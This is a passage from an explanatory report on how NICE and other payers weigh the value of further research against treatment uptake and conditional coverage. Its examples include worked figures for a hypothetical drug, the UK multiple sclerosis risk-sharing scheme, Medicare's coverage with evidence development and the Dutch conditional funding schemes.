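The £1,440 depends on doctors following NICE's new advice as closely as they followed the old. In their main analysis, Fenwick and colleagues assumed that information alone would not change how many patients got each treatment. If 40% of patients kept getting the hypothetical drug after research showed it was poor value, the figure would fall to £480 and research alone would be worth nothing.

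New information can even do harm. At a threshold of £15,000 per QALY, the hypothetical drug is poor value whatever its effect, but a trial that confirmed the larger effect might still encourage doctors to prescribe it. If 40% of patients then got the drug, the health system would lose an average of £600 per eligible patient.

### Three NICE decisions

Fenwick and colleagues applied the framework to three of NICE's early decisions. They used simplified models, a threshold of £30,000 per QALY and an eight-year horizon:

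| Treatment | NICE's advice | Share of patients treated as advised | Value of perfect information | Value of perfect implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlistat for obesity | Use | 50% | £2.0m | £6.8m |
| Zanamivir for influenza | Use for high-risk patients | 0.3% | £5.6m | £6.6m |
| Removing healthy wisdom teeth | Do not do it | 20% | £0 | £5.7m |

The wisdom teeth decision shows the distinction most clearly. There was almost no doubt that routine removal was poor value, so another trial could not have improved the decision. Yet an estimated 80% of the patients concerned were still having the operation, so any money was better spent on getting dentists and surgeons to stop. For zanamivir, both research and efforts to raise uptake could have been worthwhile, depending on their cost.

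The value of better uptake and EVPI both depend on the threshold, but in different ways. At £26,500 per QALY, where the invented drug's EVPI peaks, raising uptake is worth almost nothing because, on average, it makes almost no difference which treatment patients get. At £35,000, EVPI is lower, but the drug is clearly better on average and full uptake would add £1,740 per patient.

### Uptake that rises slowly

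Doctors change their practice gradually after a trial's results are published. *Adjusting estimates of the expected value of information for implementation* (Andronis and Barton, 2015) adjusts the value of a trial to account for this. Its example is a trial comparing cisplatin with carboplatin, two drugs combined with other chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer. Doctors were using the two about equally. Cisplatin looked slightly cheaper and more effective, but had only a 58% chance of being better value.

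The proposed trial would enrol 900 people. Andronis and Barton assumed that use of whichever drug it favoured would rise by five percentage points a year, from 50% of patients to 75%. The trial was worth £25 million with immediate and complete uptake, but £8 million with gradual uptake. If it cost £10 million, it would appear to gain £15 million under the assumption of immediate uptake but would lose about £2 million under gradual uptake.

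This result was sensitive to the final level of uptake. If uptake reached 85% of patients instead of 75%, the trial would be worth £11.4 million and could again justify a £10 million cost. Andronis and Barton based their uptake figures on discussions with experts and accepted that such forecasts are "guesses surrounded by uncertainty". They also counted benefits from the first year, as if the trial's results were already available, so even the £8 million figure was probably too high.

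The value of the trial also depends on what doctors would do without it. Andronis and Barton assumed that the even split would continue. Eckermann and Willan (2016) called for appropriate attention to this assumption in a published response, *Expected value of sample information with imperfect implementation*. The original figures imply that about £2.2 million of the trial's £8 million value would come from doctors using cisplatin more often, which the existing evidence already supports. If doctors were going to make that change anyway, the trial would be worth only £5.8 million.

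Poor uptake can also have more than one cause. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) separately estimates the value of eliminating slow, low and delayed uptake. Separate estimates are useful because different causes may need different remedies. For example, faster funding might fix a late start but would not help if some hospitals never adopted the treatment.

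### Uptake that depends on the evidence

Doctors may also be more willing to use a treatment when the evidence for it is stronger. *Optimal clinical trial design using value of information methods with imperfect implementation* (Willan and Eckermann, 2010) allows for this when choosing the size of a trial, because a larger trial can produce stronger evidence, which may persuade more doctors. The method assumes that outcomes follow a particular statistical distribution, but the results of complex health models often do not follow it.

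According to *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021), earlier adjustments typically assumed that a study's results would not affect uptake. The paper's method instead links uptake to the strength of the evidence.

Suppose uptake of the hypothetical drug rose linearly with the chance, from 0% at a 60% chance to 100% at certainty. The chance is now 60%, so nobody would use the drug yet. A favourable result from the smaller trial described earlier would raise the chance to 87% and uptake to 68%, while one from the larger trial would raise them to 93% and 84%.

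The table shows how the ENBS of the two trials depends on uptake. In every row, doctors stop using the drug immediately if the result is unfavourable.

| Uptake of the drug when NICE recommends it | ENBS of smaller trial | ENBS of larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £34.5 million | £29.6 million |
| 40% | £7.8 million | £1.0 million |
| 40% when results arrive, then up 10 points a year; stays at 40% without a trial | £30.4 million | £19.4 million |
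| Depends on the strength of the evidence | £43.4 million | £45.9 million |

In the last row, the larger trial is the better investment, despite costing more and taking longer, because its stronger evidence would persuade more doctors to use the drug. Both trials are also worth more than they would be with full uptake. Without a trial nobody would use the drug, so a trial's value includes all the health that the drug later produces.

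The third row depends heavily on how fast uptake would rise without a trial. If it would rise just as fast over the same years, the ENBS of the smaller trial would be £20.6 million instead of £30.4 million.

Carrandi, Grove and colleagues reported in a 2024 conference abstract, *Advancing Value of Information Methods*, that nobody had empirically tested how uptake responds to research. Their exploratory work on two trials suggested that uptake can depend on the quality of the evidence, but also on cost, available resources and how practical the change is. One of the trials concerned COVID-19, and doctors changed their practice unusually quickly during the pandemic.

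Doctors sometimes adopt treatments without strong evidence. *Difficulties in knowing which critical care trial data warrant change in practice*, an article on intensive care, criticises the "undue enthusiasm" with which clinicians have adopted some less well-supported treatments. It describes how industry-sponsored guidelines on sepsis, first published in 2004, spread into practice internationally. A formula that bases uptake only on the probability of cost-effectiveness would leave out the influence of such guidelines.

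Another approach is to ask experts how uptake is likely to change over time. Grimm, Dixon and Stevens (2015), in *Assessing the expected value of research*, did this for a new screening test for pre-term birth. They used the experts' answers to fit diffusion curves, which come from marketing research and describe how a new product spreads. The experts estimated only three quantities for each curve, and could give different estimates for uptake with and without further research.

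### Paying for a trial to change practice

A trial that cannot change NICE's recommendation may still be worth funding if it persuades more doctors to follow it. The weak trial of the invented drug, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, was worth nothing by the standard calculation. But if a favourable result raised uptake from 40% to 70%, the trial would be worth £360 per patient. If the results took three years, its total value over the ten-year horizon would be £10.3 million.

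In their pre-term birth analysis, Grimm and colleagues considered a similar case, a study of 150 patients that would measure how well treatment worked after screening. The information from this study had no value for the recommendation, but they estimated that the study was worth about £335,000 because of its effect on uptake, after allowing for a three-year wait. A second study, of how well the test predicted pre-term birth, was worth £1.08 million, mostly for the information it would provide.

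Neither study looked likely to cover its cost. For the 20,000 patients affected each year, perfect information was worth £3.1 million over ten years, while immediate full uptake was worth £56.7 million. The first study would have captured less than 1% of the potential value of better uptake.

Even these figures may be too high. Heggie, Boyd and colleagues (2024) point out in their methods review, *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, that Grimm and colleagues adjusted the value of implementation for poor uptake but not the value of information. They counted the benefit of reduced uncertainty for all patients, including those who would not receive the recommended test. Pei, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2023) corrected this by applying imperfect uptake to both values in *The Value-of-Information and Value-of-Implementation from Clinical Trials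 of Diagnostic Tests*, a study of tuberculosis tests for people with HIV.

The main objection to funding trials for this reason is that there may be cheaper ways to persuade doctors. Fenwick and colleagues criticise "payback" methods, which judge research by its effect on practice, because they combine the value of learning with the value of changing behaviour. A funder then cannot tell whether to pay for a trial or a campaign. A campaign that immediately raised uptake of the invented drug from 40% to 70% would be worth £15.5 million. That is £5.2 million more than the weak trial would be worth for the same rise, because patients would not have to wait three years.

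A campaign to increase uptake may not work if doctors avoid a drug because they find the evidence unconvincing. A trial could then be the only way to change their minds. If they avoid it because they lack staff or equipment, neither a trial nor a campaign is likely to help much. Funders therefore need to know why uptake is low before they can compare the two.

NICE's powers may also have favoured research. Grimm and colleagues noted in 2015 that NICE could recommend further studies but had no mandate to recommend other ways of raising uptake. A body with only the first power might ask for a trial even when a campaign would do more good.

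Analysts seldom make this comparison. Heath, Brennan and Grimm write in *Health Technology Decision-Making in an Imperfect World* that methods combining information and implementation are unevenly developed and rarely used. Heggie and colleagues found 16 studies that took this approach, and noted that it tends to need a lot of data or many assumptions.

A break-even calculation can reduce the number of assumptions needed. For the invented drug, a campaign that immediately raised uptake by 20 percentage points would be worth about as much as the weak trial that raised it by 30 points three years later. A funder that thought a campaign could achieve at least 20 points for less than the cost of the trial could therefore prefer the campaign without an exact forecast of uptake.

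## Choosing between approval, rejection and research conditions

Even when a trial is worth running, NICE must still decide whether patients should get the treatment in the meantime. In 2012, Claxton and colleagues proposed a framework to help NICE make this decision, with four options. NICE can approve the treatment or reject it. It can also recommend the treatment "only in research" (OIR), which limits it to patients who take part in a study, or choose "approval with research" (AWR), which makes it available to all eligible patients while a study is carried out.

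The choice matters because approval can prevent further research. It weakens the manufacturer's incentive to keep testing a treatment, and it makes doctors unlikely to think it ethical to assign patients at random to the older treatment. Early approval may therefore help today's patients but leave later ones without the benefit of better evidence.

### Seven questions in order

Claxton and colleagues reduce the framework to a checklist of seven questions:

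1. Is the treatment cost-effective on current evidence, meaning that its expected net benefit is positive?
2. Would approval bring significant irrecoverable costs, which the NHS could not get back if it later withdrew the treatment?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Could the research go ahead if NICE approved the treatment? (If the treatment is not cost-effective, could the research go ahead without approval?)
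5. Will anything else that affects the decision change over time, such as the price or the competing treatments?
6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
7. Are the benefits of approval greater than its costs?

The third question is a quick check of whether population EVPI exceeds the cost of a realistic study. Omalizumab, an asthma drug that NICE considered for children aged 6 to 11, fails this check. It cost about £94,000 per QALY, and its probability of being cost-effective in the simulations was zero. Even for the children at highest risk, and at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, removing all the uncertainty would have gained only about 11 QALYs in total. NICE rejected the drug but recommended a trial of it.

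The sixth question is stricter, because it concerns a real study. It takes account of the chance that nobody will carry out the study, how long the results will take and how much uncertainty will remain afterwards. When irrecoverable costs are small, the answers lead to these recommendations:

| On current evidence, the treatment is | Is research worth its cost? | When is the research possible? | Recommendation |
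|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effective | No | – | Approve |
| Cost-effective | Yes | After approval | AWR |
| Cost-effective | Yes | Only without approval | OIR or approve, whichever is worth more |
| Not cost-effective | No | – | Reject |
| Not cost-effective | Yes | Without approval | OIR |
| Not cost-effective | Yes | Only after approval | AWR or reject, whichever is worth more |

The last row is unusual because the NHS would pay for a treatment it expects to be poor value in order to learn about it. This could make sense if the main uncertainty were about rare side effects that appear only when many people use the treatment.

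Irrecoverable costs add more routes to a recommendation. The full framework has 35, and five of them lead to OIR for a treatment that is cost-effective on current evidence. A positive expected net benefit is therefore necessary but not sufficient for outright approval.

### The invented drug under each option

At £30,000 per QALY, the invented drug has an expected net benefit of £1,200 per patient, so it passes on the first question. The smaller trial described earlier would cost £10 million, report after three years, and raise the expected net benefit to £2,760 per patient treated afterwards.

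The table compares the options over ten years. It excludes any benefit to patients in the trial and assumes for now that the NHS can start or stop using the drug at no cost.

| Option | Years 1 to 3 | Years 4 to 10 | Cost of trial | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Approve | £17.4m | £34.2m | £0 | £51.6m |
| OIR | £0 | £78.8m | £10m | £68.8m |
| AWR | £17.4m | £78.8m | £10m | £86.2m |

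AWR is the best option if the trial can go ahead after approval, since patients benefit from the drug straight away and from the evidence later. If approval would make the trial impossible, the NHS has to choose between providing the drug now and getting the evidence. OIR is then worth about £17 million more than approval, even though the drug is cost-effective on current evidence.

This advantage depends on the trial producing a result, and doing so reasonably soon. If the trial took five years instead of three, OIR would be worth only £44.3 million and the NHS should approve the drug immediately. If a failed trial still cost £10 million and left the drug unavailable for all ten years, OIR would beat approval only if the trial had at least a 78% chance of producing a result.

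### Costs that the NHS cannot get back

Some treatments need new equipment, buildings or staff training before the first patient can receive them. NICE appraisals usually spread these costs over all the patients the NHS expects to treat during the equipment's lifetime. This works if the recommendation never changes, but if NICE withdraws it after three years, the NHS has still paid for equipment meant to last ten.

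Suppose that approving the invented drug also required a one-off payment for equipment with no other use. Under AWR, the NHS would pay immediately, whatever the trial's result. Under OIR, it would pay three years later, and only if the result was favourable, which has a 62% chance. After discounting, the expected cost under OIR is about 56% of the full amount.

| One-off cost of approval | Approve | OIR | AWR |
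|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £51.6m | £68.8m | £86.2m |
| £20m | £31.6m | £57.6m | £66.2m |
| £40m | £11.6m | £46.4m | £46.2m |
| £60m | −£8.4m | £35.2m | £26.2m |

Choosing OIR over AWR gives up £17.4 million of benefit in the first three years, but saves an expected 44p of every pound of the one-off cost. The two options are equally good when that cost is about £39.5 million. If the cost is higher, the NHS should hold the drug back until the trial results are available, even though the trial could go ahead after approval.

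Irrecoverable costs can also justify rejecting a cost-effective treatment when no research is planned. If the invented drug needed £20 million of equipment and a better drug was certain to replace it after two years, the NHS would spend the £20 million to gain only about £11.8 million.

A treatment can have irrecoverable costs even if it needs no equipment. Many treatments cost a lot at the start and produce most of their health benefits years later. If a patient can safely wait, the NHS can put off the initial cost until it knows more. But for a patient who needs treatment today, the possibility of better evidence next year should not affect the choice.

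### Angina and clopidogrel compared

Two of the case studies by Claxton and colleagues show why this difference matters. In the first, enhanced external counterpulsation (EECP), the angina treatment, cost about £19,400 per QALY, so it was only just cost-effective at a threshold of £20,000. Across ten years of patients, the expected net benefit was £28 million, but the machines cost £170 million, or 19% of the total cost.

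The average patient's health gains would take 14 years to make up for the initial cost of treatment. There was also a 57% chance that ordinary care was the better choice, and perfect information would have been worth £186 million. Many patients with angina could start treatment later if a trial supported it. Allowing the treatment only in research (OIR) may be better than approval here, but the calculation has to include the loss to any patients who die or get worse while waiting.

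The most valuable thing to learn was how much EECP improved quality of life after one year, so the trial would not necessarily have needed long follow-up. Following patients for four years would have produced more information, but the extra value was small compared with the loss from waiting longer for the results.

Clopidogrel also has costs that come before its benefits. For patients with an acute heart problem, a year of treatment would take five years to break even against aspirin alone. But these patients cannot wait for a trial, so the drug's early costs are not a reason to withhold it.

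There was still a strong case for research, because perfect information about clopidogrel would have been worth £104 million. The most valuable evidence concerned the drug's effect on deaths. Measuring that effect would probably require a randomised trial, the kind of study that approval is most likely to prevent. The main questions were therefore whether researchers could still recruit patients for a trial after approval, and whether the results would arrive long enough before the patent expired.

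### How a discount changes the recommendation

A lower price makes a treatment more valuable to today's patients and, as earlier examples showed, usually makes research less valuable. For the invented drug, without any one-off approval cost, the best option changes with the extra cost per patient as follows:

| Extra cost per patient | If the trial can follow approval | If approval prevents the trial |
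|---|---|---|
| Above £12,900 | Reject | Reject |
| £10,200 to £12,900 | OIR | OIR |
| £8,300 to £10,200 | AWR | OIR |
| £5,800 to £8,300 | AWR | Approve |
| Below £5,800 | Approve | Approve |

The drug's expected net benefit is zero at an extra cost of £10,200. This is too high for immediate approval if approval would prevent a worthwhile trial, although people often treat it as the most that a health system should pay. The manufacturer would have to cut the extra cost to about £8,300 to make up for the lost evidence. A discount of about £700 per patient from the current £9,000 would therefore change the best choice from OIR to approval.

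At prices below about £5,800, the trial is not worth £10 million even if it can follow approval. The discount makes the NHS's decision depend less on whether the drug adds 0.5 QALYs or 0.1, but it does not resolve that uncertainty. These figures assume that the manufacturer keeps the same price after the trial.

The blood cancer drug bortezomib shows how price and research can interact. NICE's draft guidance restricted it to clinical studies. NICE then found that nobody was planning any, removed the research option and rejected the drug. NICE approved bortezomib after the manufacturer offered a scheme to reduce the drug's cost.

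Claxton and colleagues argue that consistent use of these rules would give manufacturers a clear choice between accepting OIR at a higher price but with few sales, cutting the price to win approval, and doing the research before launch. But if a treatment might harm patients, OIR or rejection could be right even if the manufacturer gave it away.

### NICE's record up to 2010

Claxton and colleagues reviewed all 184 NICE appraisals up to January 2010 to see how NICE had used research conditions. Final guidance included a research condition in 29 of them, or 16%. Of these, 25 were "only in research" (OIR) and four were "approval with research" (AWR). Just over half of the conditions applied only to particular groups of patients.

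NICE attached these conditions to 47% of its guidance on surgical and other procedures, 27% on devices and 11% on drugs. It also used them less often over time, in six of 17 appraisals in 2000, none of 21 in 2007 and one of 19 in 2009. The decline coincided with a new process for appraising single treatments, which put more of the burden of proof on manufacturers. Claxton and colleagues suggest that discounts and difficulty getting the research funded may also have contributed.

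In 23 of the 25 cases, the committees used OIR for treatments they did not consider cost-effective. The two exceptions were a new method of preparing cervical screening samples and computerised therapy for mental health problems. Both would have needed new facilities or training, and NICE asked for pilot programmes before national use.

Approval with research (AWR) usually meant collecting data from ordinary practice. For example, NICE approved two drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, etanercept and infliximab, but told doctors to enter consenting patients in a national register and report on them every six months. By the time NICE reviewed the drugs, new trial and register data were available, and NICE dropped the register requirement.

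None of the guidance explicitly weighed irrecoverable costs or compared the benefits of the proposed research with its cost. Some recommendations gave little detail about the research NICE wanted. The guidance on infliximab for severe flare-ups of ulcerative colitis, for example, just restricted it to clinical trials. Critics have called this kind of OIR a "polite no" because it sounds like an invitation to do research but has the effect of a rejection.

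### Whether the research happened

By the time of the study, NICE had reviewed ten of the 29 recommendations, and new evidence was available for seven. It dropped the research condition for four of these seven, kept it for two and changed it for the computerised therapy. For the three without relevant new evidence from trials, it tightened one condition, left one unchanged and removed one because demand for the drug in that group of patients had fallen and further research looked impractical.

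Seven out of ten is probably too high as a general success rate. A lack of evidence can delay a review, so the completed reviews may be the ones where research went well. NICE had postponed six other reviews until results from ongoing research were available, and cancelled two because no new evidence had appeared. It is also unclear how much of the research would have happened without NICE's recommendations.

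One reason for the uneven record is that NICE had no budget for research and could not make anyone else do it. With AWR, it also could not credibly threaten to withdraw approval. If a manufacturer never did the study it had promised, the evidence three years later would be the same as when NICE approved the drug, and NICE would struggle to justify refusing new patients a drug that earlier patients had received. Claxton and colleagues concluded that AWR would need contracts with penalties that the authorities could enforce.

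### What NICE's manual now allows

AWR was not a formal category in the period they reviewed. NICE's manual, updated in March 2026, now includes a version of it for medicines, called managed access. The main options are:

| Recommendation | When a committee may use it | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Can be used | The evidence supports use, at least for some patients | All eligible patients, or a specified group |
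| Managed access (medicines only) | The medicine could plausibly be cost-effective, but the evidence is too uncertain | Eligible patients, for a limited period |
| Use while evidence is generated (devices, diagnostics and digital products) | Exceptional cases with potential benefits but weak evidence | Allowed, but the NHS does not have to pay |
| More research needed (the current wording for OIR) | Potential benefits but weak evidence, and a study is appropriate | Only in research, and the NHS does not have to pay |
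| Should not be used | The evidence does not support use and more is unlikely to help | None |

For managed access, the company must propose a data collection plan and a price deal. NICE then checks whether the data could settle the main uncertainties without too much work for the NHS. Collection can last up to five years, and the money comes from dedicated funds instead of the routine NHS budget.

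The manual also makes the threat of withdrawal more credible. NICE reappraises the medicine at the end of the period and cannot recommend managed access again. It withdraws the guidance if the company does not submit evidence, and can withdraw it if the company breaks its data collection commitments and no remedy would work. These rules partly answer the objection about fairness, because everyone knows from the beginning that access is temporary.

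Before recommending OIR, committees must consider many of the factors in the 2012 framework. The manual's list includes the value of more evidence, whether the recommendation would make research harder, how likely the study is to happen and how long it would take. It does not include irrecoverable costs. Committees must weigh the benefits of wider access for current patients against the benefits of better evidence for current and future patients.

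The manual does not call for a value-of-information analysis in its sections on uncertainty, managed access or committee recommendations. Its closest guidance is that companies' models should give the probability that knowing the true cost-effectiveness would change the decision, and that committees should consider the chance of an error and its consequences. For the invented drug, that would mean reporting a 40% chance of error and discussing the consequences. But nobody would have to calculate the population EVPI or compare it with the cost of a trial.

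A bigger difference from the framework is that the committee first considers whether it can recommend a medicine outright, and turns to managed access only if it cannot. A committee that was satisfied with the invented drug's expected net benefit could therefore approve it and never consider AWR, which would be worth £34.5 million more. However, the drug's ICER of about £26,500 is within the range where committees must take uncertainty into account, so they might well decide against outright approval. Even then, the choice would depend on how much uncertainty they were willing to accept, and they would not calculate what the research was worth.

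### Patients who have to wait and patients who pay

Patients have an obvious objection to OIR. The hypothetical drug is better than the existing treatment even if its effect is small, and the only doubt is whether it is good enough to justify its price. Under OIR, the NHS would deny a better drug to everyone outside the trial and to trial patients assigned the old treatment. Access might also depend on living near a participating hospital.

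This conflicts with a common rule in medical research, that a randomised trial is ethical only if researchers are unsure which treatment is better. Claxton and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about how much better a treatment is could be enough to justify a trial, but warn that research ethics committees may refuse to allow it.

They reject the claim that OIR forces patients to take part in research. Patients who refuse still receive standard NHS care, so the trial offers them a chance of something better, and refusing leaves them no worse off. This answer is reasonable if standard care is adequate, but it is less convincing for someone who is dying and has no other effective treatment, since joining the trial may be the only way to get the drug.

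The stronger reply is that paying for the drug would take care away from other NHS patients. Over three years of OIR, 15,000 patients would go without the hypothetical drug and lose an expected total of 5,100 QALYs. But the NHS would save £135 million, which at £30,000 per QALY would produce 4,500 QALYs for other people. The net loss from waiting is therefore about 600 QALYs. After subtracting the cost of the trial, its results would be worth about 1,150 QALYs to later patients and the rest of the NHS.

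The people who gain from the savings are harder to identify than the patients who miss out on the drug, because nobody can say whose operation would have been cancelled or who will develop the disease in five years' time. NICE counts health gains equally whether or not it can identify the people who receive them, so Claxton and colleagues conclude that "only in research" (OIR) decisions are consistent with its principles. They accept that the benefits of immediate access are more certain than those of future research, which is a reason to favour approval when the two are close.

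The answer also depends on somebody doing the research. If nobody runs the trial, OIR has the same result for patients as rejecting the hypothetical drug, and there is no new evidence to help later patients. The NHS would then forgo the £51.6 million it could have expected from approving the drug at the start.

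## Running conditional coverage and managed entry agreements

A research condition is useful only if somebody does the study and the payer acts on the result, so health systems often write both duties into a contract. A managed entry agreement is a contract between a payer and a manufacturer that ties access to a discount, to outcomes or to data collection. In one kind, coverage with evidence development, the payer funds a treatment on condition that someone collects evidence about it. This can be approval with research (AWR) or "only in research" (OIR).

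Payers face this choice more often than they used to. *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam et al., 2025) describes how European regulators have licensed a growing number of medicines on limited evidence, often for rare diseases or conditions with no satisfactory treatment. HTA bodies then have to judge what these medicines add from trials that were small, short or uncontrolled.

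### Discounts, refunds and evidence

The most common managed entry agreements are simple financial ones, in which the manufacturer cuts the price and nobody has to measure anything. Under an outcome-based agreement, payment depends on how well the treatment works. In the 1990s the drug company Merck promised American patients a refund if simvastatin and a diet did not bring their cholesterol down to target. *Should Canada adopt managed access agreements in Canada for expensive drugs?* describes this offer and notes that American insurers have since made many similar deals, though little information is available because the deals are confidential.

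Suppose the manufacturer of the invented drug offers the NHS a choice. It will either cut the extra cost from £9,000 to £6,600 for everyone, or keep it at £9,000 and refund £6,000 per patient if the drug's effect turns out to be small. The expected refund is 0.4 × £6,000, or £2,400, so both offers have an expected net benefit of £3,600 per patient at £30,000 per QALY. If the effect were small, the NHS would lose £3,600 per patient with the discount but break even with the refund.

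The refund, however, depends on a measurement that can be wrong. If the smaller trial described earlier determined whether a refund was due, there would be an 8% chance that the NHS got no refund on a poor drug and a 6% chance that the manufacturer had to pay one on a good drug.

A payer can easily tie a refund to cholesterol because a doctor can measure it in each patient. But when a disease worsens slowly, nobody can tell from one patient how much worse that person would have been without treatment, so the payer needs data on a large group of patients and a fair comparison.

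### What the contract has to settle

The Dutch scheme that began in 2019 shows how a payer can plan a drug's entry and exit together. Before a drug enters the scheme, the national HTA body, Zorginstituut Nederland, must find it plausible that the proposed research will settle the reimbursement decision within seven years, or 14 in special cases. The manufacturer applies jointly with an independent research institute, the relevant doctors' association and a patient organisation.

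The HTA body checks the study's planned patient population, comparator, outcomes and length. All parties then sign an agreement that includes a plan for ending access, while the health ministry negotiates the price. The manufacturer pays for data collection, but the independent institute analyses the data. Yearly reviews can change the study or stop it early.

A similar contract for the invented drug might have these terms:

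| Term | For the invented drug |
|---|---|
| Question | Does it add 0.5 QALYs per patient or only 0.1? |
| Source of data | A randomised trial against the existing treatment |
| Who pays for the research | The manufacturer, at a cost of £10 million |
| Deadline | Three years, with a yearly check on progress |
| Price in the meantime | £9,000 more than the existing treatment |
| Rule for withdrawal | After an unfavourable result, no new patients unless the extra cost falls to about £4,900 |

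Based on the earlier trial calculation, the drug's expected gain after an unfavourable result would be about 0.16 QALYs, worth about £4,900 at £30,000 per QALY. If both sides agree this figure in advance, neither can dispute what counts as a bad result after seeing the result. The contract should also specify whether patients already taking the drug can continue.

### The multiple sclerosis scheme

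Multiple sclerosis disables people over decades, but the first trials of drugs to slow it lasted two or three years. In those trials, three beta interferon products and glatiramer acetate reduced relapses by about 30%, but the evidence on disability was weaker. The drugs cost between £6,650 and £12,068 per patient per year, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2001), and in 2002 NICE declined to recommend them.

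After strong opposition from patients, doctors and manufacturers, the Department of Health and the four companies set up a risk-sharing scheme. The NHS would pay for the drugs while researchers followed a large group of patients for ten years. Every two years, analysts would compare the patients' disability with a target. If the results missed the target by more than an agreed margin, the price would change so that the drugs cost no more than £36,000 per QALY.

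Recruitment went well. *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (Pickin, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) reports that 5,560 patients at 70 centres agreed to take part by 2005. But the study had no control group. Many patients and doctors would have refused random assignment to no treatment, because the drugs already had a proven effect on relapses, and the companies would not allow random assignment between their products. The analysts instead compared the British patients with records of untreated patients in Ontario, Canada.

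When the Department put the research contract out to tender again, the University of Sheffield team that had been running the study did not apply because it objected to the proposed terms on data access and publication. A contract research company took over.

Boggild, Palace and colleagues published the first results in *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* (2009), seven years after the scheme began. In the main analysis, treated patients got worse faster than the untreated comparison group. The "deviation score", which measured how far the results fell short of the target, was 113%, but it ranged from −72% to 156% under different assumptions. The best figure, −72%, came from using patients' raw disability scores at the start instead of a "no improvement" rule. The researchers concluded that it was too early to judge whether the drugs were cost-effective.

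Critics thought this broke the agreement. *NHS nil, Drug Industry 5*, an article on the Straight Statistics website, argues that under the scheme's rules the companies should have had to pay the NHS to use their drugs. Instead, the committee in charge called a price change "premature" and the NHS went on paying close to full price. The article also cites health economist James Raftery's estimate that the scheme was costing £50 million a year.

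Both sides had a reasonable point. The results were too unreliable to set a fair price, but the companies benefited from this because the existing price stayed in place until someone could prove it wrong. A contract could avoid this by reducing the price automatically whenever a review is late or inconclusive, and repaying the manufacturer if later results are good.

The results looked much better after the analysts replaced the Ontario records with records from British Columbia and added a second statistical model. Among patients with the relapsing-remitting form of the disease, the drugs had slowed disability progression after six years by 24% in one model and 40% in the other. UK Medicines Information's *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of interferon beta and glatiramer acetate* reports that the drugs met the £36,000 target when the analysts projected the results over 20 years.

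*Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* (Palace, Duddy and colleagues, 2018) reported the final results. After ten years, the estimates for the same form of the disease had fallen to 14% and 31%. Across all patients, half of those treated needed a stick to walk 100 metres by 12.5 years. Without treatment, half would have needed one by an estimated 8.4 years. The benefit was largest in the first year or two and then shrank.

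Structural uncertainty was still considerable. For all patients, the estimated slowing of disability was 28% in one model and 7% in the other. When the analysts let the second model's probabilities of getting worse vary over time, its estimate rose to 24%. The estimates of lost quality of life, which matter more for cost per QALY, were much closer, at 23% and 24%.

### What the scheme changed

NICE appraised the drugs again after the scheme ended. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, the committee preferred the scheme's evidence to the trials because the follow-up was longer and the patients were more like those in ordinary NHS care. In earlier appraisals of other multiple sclerosis drugs, committees had assumed that the benefit fell by a quarter after two years and by half after five. With ten years of data, the committee needed such an assumption only for later years.

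After evidence showed that the drugs worked, NICE still had to decide whether they were worth their prices. Its *Appraisal consultation document* (2017) recommended only Extavia, a beta interferon that came onto the market too late to join the scheme. FDAnews' *NICE Approves Three MS Drugs After Price Reductions* (2018) reported that NICE also accepted Avonex, Rebif and Copaxone (glatiramer acetate) in May 2018, after their manufacturers cut prices. NICE rejected Betaferon, which is the same drug as Extavia but cost more.

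NICE let existing patients stay on treatment, as its *Final appraisal determination document* explains. The experiment in paying by results ended 16 years after the original refusal, and the four recommended brands now have simple discount schemes.

The scheme also affected decisions about other drugs, which a temporary decision can do long before its evidence arrives. While the scheme ran, NICE appraised several newer treatments, generally comparing them with the older drugs and assuming that the scheme kept those drugs cost-effective. Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme* reports Raftery's objection that the newer drugs therefore had to compete only with drugs that were poor value.

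### Medicare's record since 2005

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, uses coverage with evidence development much more for devices than for drugs. In *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program*, Janda, Moneer and colleagues (2025) found 26 products and services with research requirements in July 2023. Nineteen were devices, five came from blood or tissue, and two were drugs.

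Medicare had approved 116 studies under conditional coverage. Only 32 were complete, 14 had stopped early, and the status of 16 was unknown. Fifty-seven of the studies had reported results.

The research requirements rarely led to a final decision. *Real-world evidence for coverage determination of treatments for rare diseases* cites a study of 26 Medicare programmes between 2005 and 2021. The programmes lasted from one to 16 years. Medicare dropped the research requirement in three of them and stopped paying for the treatment in two. Many of the others did not produce evidence that could help Medicare revise its original decision.

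In 2022 Medicare applied the approach to aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, and limited coverage to people in approved studies. Registry data were meant partly to check whether the results of controlled trials also appeared in ordinary practice. A registry can help with that, and it may pick up side effects that trials missed. But if it follows only treated patients, it cannot show how quickly they would have declined without the drug. The multiple sclerosis scheme had the same problem.

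### Two Dutch schemes

The Netherlands first tried conditional funding for expensive hospital medicines between 2006 and 2012. The scheme allowed four years to collect evidence on how doctors used each medicine and whether it was cost-effective. Of the 12 medicines that reached the four-year point, 11 needed more time for research. Even then, the research did not provide enough evidence for a decision.

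The 2019 scheme was partly a response to these problems. It sets a separate question and deadline for each medicine, and concentrates on whether the medicine works instead of how cost-effective it is in practice. The health ministry expected about two medicines a year to enter. By April 2025 there had been only six, including one still in negotiations:

| Medicine | Used for | Position in April 2025 |
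|---|---|---|
| Larotrectinib and entrectinib | Cancers with a particular genetic change | Regular funding after 22 months |
| Ataluren | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Ended after it lost its European licence |
| Parathyroid hormone (Natpar) | Hormone replacement | Ended after the manufacturer stopped production |
| Teduglutide (Revestive) | A condition outside cancer | In the scheme |
| Atidarsagene autotemcel | A rare inherited disease | Agreement and price not yet settled |

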